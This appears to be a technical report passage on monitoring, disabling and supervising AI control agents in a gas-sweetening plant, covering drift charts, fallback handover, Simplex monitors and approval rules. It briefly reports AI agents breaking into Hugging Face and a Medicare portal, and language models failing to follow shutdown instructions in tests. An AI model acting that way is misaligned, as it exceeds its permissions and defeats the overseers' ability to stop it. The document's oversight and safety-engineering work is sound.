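No single error is more than two standard deviations from normal, so a conventional control chart, which alerts only when one reading is more than three standard deviations out, would not have raised an alert. On average, that chart needs about 44 readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while the CUSUM needs 10.4. A shift of that size adds an average of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the CUSUM every hour, so the sum takes about ten hours to reach the alert threshold of 5.

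With these settings, chance alone will also push a sum over the threshold about once every 465 readings on average, or every 19 days. Other thresholds can be compared using tables from SAS, a statistical software company. The figures below keep the allowance at 0.5 and convert readings to hours.

| Threshold *h* | Average time between false alarms | False alarms a year | Average time to find a shift of 1 standard deviation | Average time to find a shift of 0.5 |
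|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59 hours (2.5 days) | 149 | 6.4 hours | 17 hours |
| 4 | 168 hours (7 days) | 52 | 8.4 hours | 27 hours |
| 5 | 465 hours (19 days) | 19 | 10.4 hours | 38 hours |
| 6 | 1,277 hours (53 days) | 7 | 12.4 hours | 51 hours |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 delays detection of a one-standard-deviation shift by about two hours and cuts false alarms by almost two-thirds. Two hours hardly matter for fouling that develops over months, so 6 may be the better choice. A plant with many charts has even more reason to raise the threshold, because 20 independent charts set at 5 would together produce a false alarm roughly every day.

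These figures assume each error is independent of the one before, which is often untrue in a plant. A hot afternoon can push several hourly errors in the same direction, and the chart will then raise more false alarms than the table predicts. Engineers can estimate the real false alarm rate by running the chart on a year of stored data. The detection times also assume a sudden shift that then stays constant. A drift that begins at zero and grows slowly will take longer to find.

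The CUSUM chart is far too slow for a sudden emergency. In the example log, only eight minutes passed between the hydrogen sulphide alarm and the trip. Alarms and the safety system have to deal with such emergencies, while the CUSUM chart finds slow changes that would otherwise make them more frequent. For large, sudden errors, a plant can also run the conventional chart, which detects a shift of three standard deviations slightly faster than the CUSUM.

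### From an alert to a decision

CISA advises plants to compare the number of false positives with how often real faults occur. Suppose the gas-sweetening unit drifts significantly twice a year and the chart catches it both times. Engineers would get about 21 alerts a year at a threshold of 5 and about 9 at a threshold of 6, with 2 real alerts in either case. An engineer who has found nothing behind the last ten alerts will probably look less carefully at the eleventh, so the higher threshold may lead to a faster human response even though it delays the alert by two hours.

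The engineer checks the instruments first because this is quick. If the two analysers and a laboratory sample agree, the extra hydrogen sulphide is real, and the engineer looks for a change in the incoming gas, the amine or the equipment. If none of these has changed but the agent now chooses different flows under the same conditions, the agent or one of its inputs has changed.

Retraining the model automatically whenever the alert sounds can hide a faulty analyser. *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026), a paper on models that estimate plant measurements, suggests retraining daily or weekly when a process drifts slowly, or when errors stay above a threshold for several periods in a row. It offers this as a rule of thumb, not a result from a working plant. Retraining works well if the process has changed. But if an analyser has drifted, retraining on its readings teaches the model to reproduce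 the error, and the alert stops even though the readings are still wrong.

The same paper suggests another trigger, a fall in performance relative to a recent baseline. This trigger can miss a slow decline because the baseline declines too. If accuracy falls by 1 percent a month and the monitor compares each month only with the one before, it never finds a fall of more than 1 percent. The plant should keep a fixed reference from the period when it approved the agent.

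*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) proposes a more cautious rule. If a detector finds drift but there are too few confirmed correct answers to retrain safely, the system alerts a person and temporarily monitors more closely. It retrains only if enough answers arrive while the drift signal is still active. In the gas plant, the confirmed answers would be laboratory results, and closer monitoring could mean sampling every two hours instead of once a shift. The rule comes from general machine learning, where a wrong prediction may cost only money. In a hazardous plant, engineers should also review the retrained model as a change to the plant before anyone puts it into service. If the agent could cause harm in the meantime, someone may have to disable it and hand over control to the fallback controller.

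### Treating a model update as a change to the plant

Process safety already has a procedure for handling changes, called management of change. OSHA's rule requires a company to have written procedures for changing chemicals, technology, equipment or operating methods, and to address five considerations before making a change. The rule dates from 1992 and was not written for learned agents, but on any reasonable reading a model that sets steam flow is part of the process technology.

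| What the company must consider | Question about a new version of the gas-sweetening agent |
|---|---|
| Technical basis for the change | What did the supplier alter, and which problem does that solve? |
| Effect on safety and health | Does the new version cut steam further than the old one when the incoming gas is rich? |
| Changes to operating procedures | Do operators need new instructions for when the agent reaches a limit? |
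| Time period | Is this a trial, and which version runs when it ends? |
| Authorisation | Has the engineering manager accepted the update in writing? |

The company must also inform and train the affected workers before starting up the changed process. OSHA exempts "replacements in kind", such as swapping a worn pump for an identical one. A new model with the same inputs and outputs as the old one does not qualify, because the two can still choose different flows in conditions that neither test covered.

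A silent update bypasses all of this, because nobody at the plant knows there is a change to review. Something similar happened with the switch that failed at Buncefield. Its test lever could disable it by falling below the horizontal, so the lever had to be padlocked in place. The manufacturer did not explain this to the company that installed the switch in July 2004, whose staff apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off. The depot's safety report required a management of change exercise for replacing critical equipment, but nobody carried one out. Workers tested the switch periodically, but the lever could drop after each test, so a successful test did not mean the switch would work afterwards.

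Contracts and blocking remote installation are the main defence against silent updates, but the plant can also check for them. If the model runs on site, software can check every hour that its file is identical to the approved one. If it runs on the supplier's servers, engineers can send it the same recorded situations every day and compare its answers with earlier ones. The answers should match exactly for a control agent that always gives the same response to the same situation, but a language-model agent's answers will vary, so engineers have to repeat each case and look for a change in how often it recommends a shutdown, for example.

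Once the plant knows about an update, it can test the new version in stages. CISA recommends starting on equipment built for testing, moving to realistic systems outside production, and only then testing in production. The gas-sweetening agent's new version could also go through a further stage, computing flows for a few weeks while the old version still controls the valves. When the new version takes over, engineers can make the drift chart more sensitive by starting both sums at half the threshold instead of zero. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, this cuts the average time to find a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 readings to 6.35, while false alarms increase only slightly, from one in 465 readings to one in 430.

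A full review takes weeks, but an update that closes a security hole may be urgent. Sorting changes into categories, as IMDA advises, helps because a corrected label on a screen needs little review, while a retrained model needs a full one. If a security fix can't wait, the plant can run the process on the fallback controller until the review is complete. The plant will lose some energy savings, but it will avoid running an agent that is untested or has a known security hole.

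### Auditing the people who oversee the agent

An audit of the agent alone would miss the people the plant relies on to catch the agent's mistakes. Independent auditors had examined the safety management systems at Buncefield before the accident, but the Competent Authority found that auditing had concentrated on whether a system was in place and had not covered whether anyone used it or whether it worked. In 2004, auditors also commented on the need for competent contractors and coordinators, but the depot appears to have done little in response. OSHA's rule at least requires a documented response to every audit finding.

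IMDA suggests two measures of human oversight for agents. The override rate is the share of the agent's actions that reviewers reject or change, and a low rate may mean that they approve everything. The review time is how long reviewers take to decide, and a very short time may mean that they are tired or trust the agent too much. IMDA also recommends looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

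Each of these figures can mislead on its own. A low override rate may mean that the agent is good. An experienced engineer can properly approve a routine grease job in five seconds, but not a permit to weld beside a gas line. If one reviewer rejects 15 percent of recommendations while the rest reject 2 percent, that reviewer may be the only one reading them. An auditor can use the figures to decide where to look, but then has to examine the decisions themselves.

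Seeded test errors provide a more direct measurement because the auditor knows the right answer in advance. For a maintenance agent, the auditor might insert a work order that isolates the wrong valve and record whether the reviewer rejects it. Software must then block the order, even if the reviewer approves it. Auditors should test control-room supervision in a simulator, because an operator who believes a false reading on a live process display may change a real flow.

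A handful of tests proves little, because a reviewer who misses one error in four would still catch ten in a row about 6 percent of the time. Designers typically assume that operators responding to alarms fail one time in ten. To be 95 percent confident that a reviewer misses errors less often than that, the auditor needs 29 catches without a miss. Most plants would have to spread these tests over a whole crew and many months. Too many tests would also make reviewers look for tests instead of faults, or take time they need for real work. The results should lead first to changes in workload, screens and training. If managers use them mainly to punish individuals, reviewers will reject anything doubtful, and the override rate will become much less informative.

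### Detection delays in two 2026 incidents

Two incidents outside industry show how long an agent's actions can go unnoticed or unexplained. Agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its August *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. In the other incident, an agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, on 18 June. This came to light in August, more than six weeks later.

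These delays do not apply directly to a plant, where pressure and gas sensors may reveal a harmful action within minutes. They are most relevant to agents whose actions leave no immediate physical trace, such as editing maintenance records or downgrading an alarm. A wrong entry could remain in a database for six weeks before a technician relies on it.

The Hugging Face case also shows that the people affected may discover a problem before those who run the agent. At a gas plant, the first to notice could be the pipeline company that receives the treated gas or a contractor who finds a valve in the wrong position. They need a number to call, and whoever answers must be able to match the report with the agent's log. The Medicare case is a reason to search old records as well as live data. When engineers discover a new kind of failure, they should write a rule to detect it and run that rule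 over all the data the plant has stored, in case the failure has already happened.

### How much evidence comes from working plants

There is more advice on monitoring than published evidence of how well it works. CISA recommends statistical checks for outliers, dashboards in the control room and thresholds at which a plant returns to a system without AI. Its guidance is voluntary and includes no measurements of how well these work for agents. ISACA's article is an opinion piece. The supplier's published results from Yokkaichi and Fadhili do not include how often a monitor raised an alert or how long it took to find a fault.

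The wider field has not settled on methods either. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards institute NIST, quotes practitioners who repeatedly ask for guidance on how to monitor AI after deployment. NIST based the report on three workshops and a literature review covering AI in general, so it does not show whether process plants are better or worse off than other users. Plants may have one advantage, since control engineers have used charts like the CUSUM for decades.

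The companies already running agents could supply much of the missing evidence. ENEOS Materials formally adopted its agent at Yokkaichi in 2023, so its records may now cover several winters and summers. An independent auditor could apply a drift chart to those records and publish the number of alerts, the share that were real and the delay before anyone acted. These results would be better evidence of the agent's safety than more data on steam savings, and the company would not have to reveal how the model works.

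## Disabling an agent without endangering the plant

Suppose an engineer investigates an alert from the drift chart and finds that the gas-sweetening AI agent itself is at fault. The engineer would naturally want to switch it off, but "switching it off" can mean several different acts, some of which do nothing to make the process safer.

### From one command to the whole process

| Act | What changes | What carries on | In the gas-sweetening unit |
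|---|---|---|---|
| Override one action | A person cancels or replaces a single command | The agent, which may repeat the command | Operator B raises steam from 19.0 to 20.0 t/h |
| Pause the agent | The agent sends no new commands | The process, at the last set values | Steam stays at 19.0 t/h while an engineer checks an analyser |
| Revoke its access | Other systems reject everything the agent sends | The agent's software, and any work it has already started | The basic control system ignores all requests from SWEET-01 |
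| Hand over to a fallback controller | A conventional controller or a person takes over the agent's task | The process, under active control | The fallback controller sets steam and amine circulation |
| Shut down the process | Operators or the safety system stop production | Whatever keeps the stopped plant safe, such as cooling or pressure relief | The gas outlet closes and someone stops the supply upstream |

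An operator's override may last only until the agent's next decision. If the operator raises the steam and the agent cuts it again five minutes later, the operator is competing with the agent instead of supervising it. The basic control system should hold the operator's value until the operator releases it.

Pausing an agent and revoking its access can look the same on a screen, but a pause may depend on the agent's own software to carry it out, whereas revocation makes the receiving equipment reject the agent's commands. Neither one cancels work the agent has already started. If a maintenance agent issues a work order for the wrong pump at noon and loses its access at one o'clock, a technician may still take that pump out of service at two. Whoever revokes the access also has to find and cancel the agent's pending work.

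Shutting down the process is the most drastic act and carries its own risks. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, warn that needless shutdowns increase the risk of accidents during restart. Bridges and Dowell helped originate layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a common method for estimating accident risk in process plants. A plant that shuts down whenever its agent misbehaves could therefore have more accidents than one that hands over to a fallback controller and keeps running.

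### Why a plant can be unsafe with its agent off

Gas keeps flowing into the absorber even when the agent is off. If someone pauses the agent just after it has cut steam and circulation by 5 percent, both flows stay at the reduced rates. If the incoming gas then turns richer, hydrogen sulphide will climb to the trip point with the agent off. A broken connection could be worse if the control system treated the missing signal as zero and closed the steam valve. Engineers have to decide in advance what each flow does when the agent's signal disappears.

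A power grid can tolerate even less of a gap in control. Generation has to match consumption from moment to moment. If consumption is higher, the grid's frequency falls, and if it falls too far, generators disconnect to protect themselves, which makes the shortage worse. Sharma and Pursiainen would automate load balancing at the millisecond scale, which is too fast for an operator who disabled the agent to take over by hand. Shutting down the grid is not safe either, because hospitals and water pumps depend on it. Another automatic controller has to be ready, such as the governors that raise a generator's output when the frequency drops.

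CISA recommends a failsafe that returns any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control. It also advises plants to update their existing safety and incident procedures to cover the AI system's new failure states and ways to bypass or replace the system. Updating existing procedures is better than writing a separate AI manual because the control-room operator may not know at first that the agent is causing the problem.

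### A handover at 02:33

In the example log, the hydrogen sulphide alarm sounded at 02:31 and the safety system closed the gas outlet at 02:39. Suppose operator B had disabled the agent at 02:33, when the analyser read 4.5 ppm.

B's button triggers the handover. A timer that detects a silent agent, or software that detects a dangerous trend, could start the same sequence, so the crew would have only one to learn.

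The basic control system then stops accepting the agent's requests and freezes both flows at their current values, with steam at 19.0 t/h. The freeze prevents two controllers from moving the same valve. It should last only a second or two, because the frozen values caused the trouble.

Next, the fallback controller takes over without a jump in the set values. Suppose it calculates the steam flow *F* as

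*F* = *K* × *e* + *I*

where *e* is the hydrogen sulphide reading minus its 2 ppm target, *K* is a fixed gain of 0.4 t/h per ppm, and *I* is a term that keeps growing while the reading is too high. At 02:33, *e* is 2.5 ppm, so the first part is 1.0 t/h. If *I* still has the value 20.0 from the last time the controller ran, *F* is 21.0, and the steam jumps by 2 t/h at once. Such a jump could upset the regenerator. To avoid it, the control system sets *I* to 19.0 − 1.0 = 18.0 at the moment of transfer. The fallback controller then starts at exactly 19.0 t/h and raises the steam from there as *I* grows. Engineers call this bumpless transfer.

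A smooth start takes time, and little remains when the reading is already halfway to the trip point. Engineers may decide to allow a limited jump towards more steam, which is the safer direction for this hazard, but never a jump towards less.

B now needs confirmation that the handover worked. The screen should show which controller is active, and the flow meter should show the steam flow rising. If it isn't rising fast enough, B can switch both flows to manual control. CISA warns that people who rely on AI can lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand. Running the unit on the fallback controller for one shift a month, and by hand for part of that shift, would maintain those skills and show whether the fallback still works.

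The last step is deciding when the agent may return. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two arrangements. An unlatched system gives control back as soon as the process is within its safe region. A latched system waits for a separate release condition, such as a fixed time or a person's decision. In the gas unit, an unlatched system could return control to the agent once the fallback controller had brought the reading down, and the agent could then cut the steam and lose control again. Suitable release conditions would be four hours of normal readings, a known cause, and an engineer's signature. The agent should then start from the current flows so that the return handover doesn't cause a jump either.

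### Watchdog timers and stop categories

A watchdog timer detects an agent that has stopped working. The agent sends a signal, called a heartbeat, each time it completes a decision, and each heartbeat restarts a countdown in the basic control system. If the countdown reaches zero, the handover begins. The heartbeat should come from the decision process, since a separate program could keep sending it after the agent froze.

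An agent that is running normally but making bad decisions still sends a normal heartbeat. The agents in the Swedish kiln simulation, which overlooked a drifting sensor, would have passed a heartbeat check throughout. Hobbs and colleagues pair heartbeats with reasonableness checks, which reject incoming data outside a plausible range. Those checks would also miss slow drift, so a watchdog cannot replace monitoring.

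Machine builders have long classified stops by what happens to the power. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* sets out the categories in NFPA 79, a US standard for industrial machinery:

- Category 0 removes power from the moving parts immediately, so the machine comes to rest without control.
- Category 1 uses power to bring the machine to rest, then removes it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to rest under control and leaves the power on.

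Emergency stops may use only category 0 or 1, according to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, which summarises an older edition of the international standard. A category 0 stop cuts the power, but this does not always stop a machine quickly. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* explains that the drive coasts, and outside forces affect how long it takes to come to rest. A hoist holding a heavy load also needs a brake.

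These categories apply directly to an agent that moves a robot arm or a conveyor. They do not cover software that sets flows in a column, but the comparison is useful. Cutting the agent's connection without warning resembles category 0. Handing over control before revoking access resembles category 1, and is usually the better choice for a continuous process. Pausing the agent resembles category 2, because it keeps the means to act.

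The emergency-stop standard's rule on resets also suits agents. The stop stays in force until someone resets it at the place where it was triggered, and the reset permits a restart but must not cause one. Likewise, restarting the agent's server after a fault should never put the agent back in control of the steam.

### The Simplex design

The operating limits in the gas-sweetening unit did not prevent the shutdown, because they apply to the agent's commands regardless of the state of the plant. The Simplex design addresses this by making the agent's authority depend on that state.

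Engineers first proposed Simplex for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It has three parts. A high-performance controller, here the agent, normally runs the process but is not guaranteed to be safe. A simpler, safe controller is available to take over. A monitor switches control between them, using a rule that engineers must design for each system.

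The safe controller can perform worse than the agent, for example by wasting steam, as long as it keeps the gas within limits. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) extends this reasoning to controllers built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind language-model agents. A plant can use a powerful model that nobody has fully verified, because not every safety claim depends on the model being correct. Much of the safety case then depends on showing that the monitor and the safe controller work.

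The monitor has to switch to the backup controller while recovery is still possible, which means before the system reaches a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't brake in time. They therefore distinguish the states that break no limit from the smaller set of safe states, from which the backup controller can keep the system within its limits indefinitely.

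A simple version of the rule for the gas unit predicts the peak reading as

peak = *c* + *r* × *τ*

where *c* is the current hydrogen sulphide reading, *r* is how fast it is rising, and *τ* is the time the safe controller needs to stop the rise. In the example log, the reading went from 3.5 to 8.0 ppm in eight minutes, or about 0.56 ppm a minute. If *τ* is six minutes, the reading climbs another 3.4 ppm after the switch. The monitor must then act before the reading passes 4.6 ppm, although the trip point is 8.0. Operator B's handover at 4.5 ppm was barely in time. With a safety margin of 1 ppm, the monitor would have switched at 3.6 ppm, about when the alarm sounded.

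A real monitor needs a better forecast than a straight-line extrapolation. It can calculate the safe region in advance, or repeatedly simulate what the backup controller would do from the present state. Hobbs and colleagues note that the advance calculation can become intractable for complex systems, while simulations become more sensitive to noise the further ahead they run. In the gas unit, the forecast would also depend on the composition of the incoming gas, which the plant had last sampled more than four hours earlier.

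The backup controller may also be unproven, since many conventional controllers have worked for years without a mathematical proof that they keep a process safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that checks during operation can replace the need to prove the backup controller safe in advance. Their method doesn't require knowing how either controller works internally.

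Designers also disagree about whether a disabled agent should regain control. In the traditional design, the safe controller keeps control permanently once it takes over, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). The paper's own design can return control to the learned controller, and it retrains that controller during operation after a mistake. Permanent exclusion is too strict for a plant that has found and fixed a faulty sensor. Retraining during operation is harder to accept, because it changes the model without the review that any other change to the plant would receive.

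### Results from aircraft and an energy plant

In May 2016, a switching design saved an F-16 fighter and its student pilot, who had passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the pilot's instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then took control, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

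Hobbs and colleagues, who introduce their tutorial with this case, also describe what made pilots accept the system. Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. Pilots can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Control-room operators might well turn off a monitor that repeatedly takes control of the process from the agent for no reason.

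Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler method on a modified F-16. Their system blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre instead of switching between them, and gives the backup more weight as the aircraft nears a limit. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the aircraft stayed within every limit on acceleration, altitude and position, even when the pilot tried to break them. If the gas unit used the same method, and the agent requested 19.0 t/h of steam while the fallback requested 21.0, equal weights would give 20.0.

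Both systems supervised human pilots, not learned agents, but both work without information about how the pilot reaches a decision. The difference between an aircraft and a column matters more. An F-16's motion is well understood and a recovery takes seconds, whereas a column responds over minutes to gas that the plant may not have measured recently.

Evidence from an industrial energy system shows why a plant should keep its conventional controller. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) compares a control agent with a rule-based controller over 90 simulated days and then three days on the real equipment.

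| Measure (lower is better) | Rule-based, simulated | Agent, simulated | Rule-based, real | Agent, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (euro cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Deviation in supply (kelvin) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |

The agent did better than the rule-based controller on both cost and supply deviation in simulation but worse on both in reality, even though the team had calibrated the simulation. The trial lasted only three days, so the small difference in cost may mean little, but the agent's supply deviation was more than three times that of the rule-based controller.

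The agent also ran the equipment differently, repeatedly switching the energy storage between charging and discharging and leaving one of the combined heat and power units idle. A fallback controller that took over then would start with a cold unit and an unusual level of stored energy. Engineers should therefore test the handover from the states the agent produces, as well as from normal operation.

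### What each layer of protection is worth

A reliable handover is only one part of the plant's protection. Layer of protection analysis estimates, to the nearest power of ten, how many times a year an initiating event would get past every layer. It extends the earlier formula, *f* × *p*, to several layers by multiplying the event's yearly frequency by each layer's probability of failure.

For the gas-sweetening unit, suppose the agent causes a dangerous rise in hydrogen sulphide 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, and the safety system fails one time in a hundred. Toxic gas then enters the pipeline

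0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year

or once in 10,000 years. The inputs are invented, but they follow convention. Kenexis' *When all you eggs are BPCS and SIS protection layers* treats 0.1 a year as the least that an analyst should assume for credible initiating events in a hazard controlled only by instruments. It is also close to the best failure rate that HSE lets an ordinary control system claim. No published plant data show that a learned agent achieves it. If the agent causes such a rise once a year, every result below is ten times worse.

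The multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent. Suppose the agent also prepares the operator's display, and the same fault that makes it cut steam makes it show a normal reading. The operator will not respond, so the calculation should give that layer no credit.

| Arrangement | Agent causes deviation (per year) | Operator fails | Safety system fails | Releases per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
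| All layers independent | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Operator's display depends on the agent | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| One faulty analyser misleads the agent, the alarm and the trip | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The shared display makes a release ten times as likely, and the shared analyser removes all the protection.

IEC 61511 lets a plant claim at most a tenfold risk reduction for a layer in its basic control system, as Kenexis explains in its podcast. The alarm reaches the operator through that system, so the plant must assume that the alarm layer fails at least one time in ten. The standard also allows at most two basic-control items per scenario. On the usual reading, a failure in the basic control system that starts the event counts as one of them. The agent acts through that system, so it should count as the first item and the alarm as the second.

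This leaves no credit for the fallback controller or the operating limits if they run in the same basic control system. An analyst who multiplied by another 0.1 for the fallback would get 0.00001 releases a year, but the standard would not support that figure. The fallback and the limits are still worth having because they may make dangerous deviations rarer. The plant can include that benefit in the initiating frequency once its records show it. To claim them as further layers, the plant would have to build and maintain them as safety equipment.

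Even two basic-control layers need more separation than many plants have. Bridges and colleagues require each layer to have its own sensors, input cards, processors, output cards and final elements such as valves. Kenexis adds that a standby copy of the control computer does not count as redundancy. A second copy of the agent would not help either, because it would make the same mistakes.

Bridges and colleagues also do not allow an analyst to count the same work group twice in a scenario, so a plant can't claim one factor of ten for operator B answering the alarm and another for a colleague on the same shift disabling the agent. They add that human responses need testing before they count at all, and that most companies they deal with have no programme for testing them.

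The safety system's one-in-a-hundred chance of failure needs the same scrutiny, because people can leave a sound device unable to work. Bridges and colleagues report that companies found the isolation valves beside pressure relief valves wrongly closed about 1 to 4 percent of the time, despite tags marking them as open. A relief valve behind a closed isolation valve gives no protection, even if it performed well on the test bench. Similarly, a trip that someone has left in bypass will not close the gas outlet.

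### When a stop button comes too late

For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. Gardhouse and colleagues call the assumptions behind this naive. An emergency switch triggered by particular events works only if someone foresaw those events, and agents often act in situations nobody foresaw. Returning a system to an earlier state requires a defined safe state, and there may be none after an irreversible action. Agents can also act faster than people can follow, especially when several work together.

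Much of this objection can be answered for control agents. The trigger doesn't have to describe what the agent might do wrong. A trip at 8 ppm of hydrogen sulphide works the same way whether the cause is a bad model, a drifting analyser or an intruder. Engineers have to foresee the plant's hazards, as they already do for conventional equipment, but not every way the agent could cause them. Equipment can also respond faster than a person.

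This approach works only if the agent can't alter the equipment that enforces the limits. Some language models have failed to comply with shutdown instructions in tests, so a stop that needs the agent's cooperation is not enough. The trip, the watchdog and the rule that rejects the agent's commands should run on hardware that the agent cannot write to, directly or through another tool. Sharma and Pursiainen find support for this in the AI Act, which calls, where relevant, for built-in constraints that the system cannot override. They also cite ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, which covers using non-AI safety functions for AI-controlled equipment.

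Analysts can also fail to foresee how dangerous a plant hazard is. Before the Buncefield explosion, according to Bridges and colleagues, most would have expected an overfilled petrol tank to cause a pool fire at worst. The depot had equipment to prevent overfilling, but an analysis that assumed nothing worse than a pool fire would have called for less protection than the real danger required.

The objection is strongest for language-model agents that work across many company systems. No single measurement shows that such an agent is going wrong, and it may have passed tasks to other agents under other identities. Each system that receives requests from the agent has to be able to reject it separately, and the plant needs a current list of those systems. The plant can restore an edited maintenance record from a backup, but it can't undo what happened while a welder relied on the wrong record,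 or recover gas that has been vented. Actions with irreversible effects need a control beforehand, either a block that the agent cannot remove or a person's approval.

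## Human intervention points: where to put them and how much time they need

A rule that a person must approve irreversible actions is little use at night if nobody has decided who that person is or what the agent does when no one answers. Engineers have to decide five things for each intervention point. In the example below, the gas-sweetening agent proposes cutting steam, but the last sample of the incoming gas is more than four hours old.

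| Item | Question | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What starts it? | Ordinary code finds that the sample is over the four-hour limit |
| Person | Who has to respond? | The control-room operator on shift |
| Information | What does that person see? | The size of the cut, the age of the sample, the current hydrogen sulphide reading, and how far steam already is below baseline |
| Authority | What may that person do? | Approve, reject, allow a smaller cut, or call for a new sample |
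| Default | What happens if nobody answers? | Steam stays where it is, and after 30 minutes both flows return to baseline |

This intervention point would have required approval for the last cut in the example log, when the gas sample was four hours and 14 minutes old. The plant would also have to sample the gas more often, because with only one sample per 12-hour shift, the agent would need approval for every cut during eight of those hours.

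Where AI changes control logic, CISA suggests triggering human intervention with safety thresholds, readings from an alternative sensor, or changes of state. The agent shouldn't decide when to ask for human intervention. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber agencies from five countries issued in May, leaves that decision to the system's designers or operators.

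IMDA advises keeping approval requests short and including the action's risk or a confidence score instead of long logs. The risk is probably more useful than the score, since showing confidence did not help people in the ship-collision experiment. IMDA also suggests matching the reviewer's response to the decision. A simple request needs only a yes or no, a complex plan may need editing, and a high-risk action can require a written reason.

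In a plant, the default action for when the human supervisor is unreachable needs the most care. It should be the safest action available, which may not be a refusal. IMDA recommends denying the agent's request, which works well for a payment because the money stays in the account. But if the agent asks to raise steam above its limit because hydrogen sulphide is climbing, a denial leaves the steam too low.

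### Four types of intervention point

| Type | If nobody responds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | The action does not happen | Requests pile up, and people approve them without reading |
| Veto within a time window | The action goes ahead when the window closes | Nobody may have seen the notice |
| Supervision by exception | The agent keeps acting; a trigger calls a person only when something looks wrong | The trigger may miss the problem |
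| Batch review | The actions have already happened; a person checks them together later | An error can repeat until the next review |

Approval keeps a person in the loop, while a veto or supervision by exception puts them on the loop. With a veto, the agent acts unless the operator stops it. If the agent gives 15 minutes' notice that it will switch to a standby pump, and the operator is away from the screen, the switch goes ahead. A veto is therefore a weak control on a night shift with one operator, even though that operator has the same power to stop the action as under an approval rule.

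Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) also list AI-assisted oversight in the companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. The joint guidance similarly recommends approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by several agents and a person for high-stakes ones. A second agent can help filter requests, but its agreement is not an independent check if it runs on the same model or reads the same analyser as the first.

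### Choosing a type

One workable rule starts with an action's severity and reversibility. An action is severe if getting it wrong could lead to an injury or a release, or weaken a protection against either. It is reversible if someone could realistically undo it before any harm occurred.

| | Reversible | Not reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | Veto within a time window | Approval before action |
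| Minor | Supervision by exception, or batch review if nothing can go wrong before the next review | Veto within a time window |

Letting silence count as consent makes sense only if the plant has reason to expect the action to be sound. If the inputs are old or outside the training data, or the agent has never taken this kind of action at the plant, the action should need approval even if the table doesn't require it. Ordinary code should make this check too.

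The plant has to compare the time a person needs with the time available. If there isn't enough time, the plant needs automatic protection or has to withhold the action from the agent. Waiting for approval can also be dangerous. If a move is within the operating limits and in the safer direction, such as adding steam when hydrogen sulphide is rising, the agent should make it at once and notify the operator.

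This rule is a design judgement unsupported by plant data. Its most debatable part is the veto for severe but reversible actions. Cautious plant managers could require approval for those as well, if operators have time to read the requests.

### Four requests from the gas-sweetening agent

| Request | Severity and reversibility | Intervention point | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut steam by 2 percent, within the limits | Minor; reversible in minutes | Supervision by exception; approval if the gas is unfamiliar or the sample is old | The agent continues in familiar conditions; otherwise steam stays put, then returns to baseline |
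| Cut steam to 8 percent below baseline, beyond the limits | Severe; reversible in minutes, but outside the range that engineers approved | Approval by the process safety engineer | Steam stays at 5 percent below baseline |
| Suppress an alarm | Severe; reversible only in theory | Approval through the plant's procedure for changing alarms; never for the hydrogen sulphide alarm | The alarm stays on |
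| Take an amine pump out of service for repair | Severe; slow to reverse once a technician has opened the pump | Approval by the shift supervisor | The order stays a draft |

The operator on shift can't approve the request to go beyond the limits, because only the process safety engineer can approve wider limits under the responsibility table, and the engineer is probably asleep at 02:14. The agent then has to wait until morning, and the only loss is a little steam. If the process needs more steam in the meantime, the operator can raise it by hand.

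Suppressing an alarm may be irreversible in practice. Anyone can switch it back on in seconds, but without the alarm, nobody may know there is a reason to. The hydrogen sulphide alarm also warns operators about the agent's own mistakes, so suppressing it would remove a check on the agent. Blocking the agent's request is better than asking an operator to approve it, since a tired operator might welcome one alarm fewer. The joint guidance is almost as strict about requests to delete logs, which it holds until a person has reviewed and approved them.

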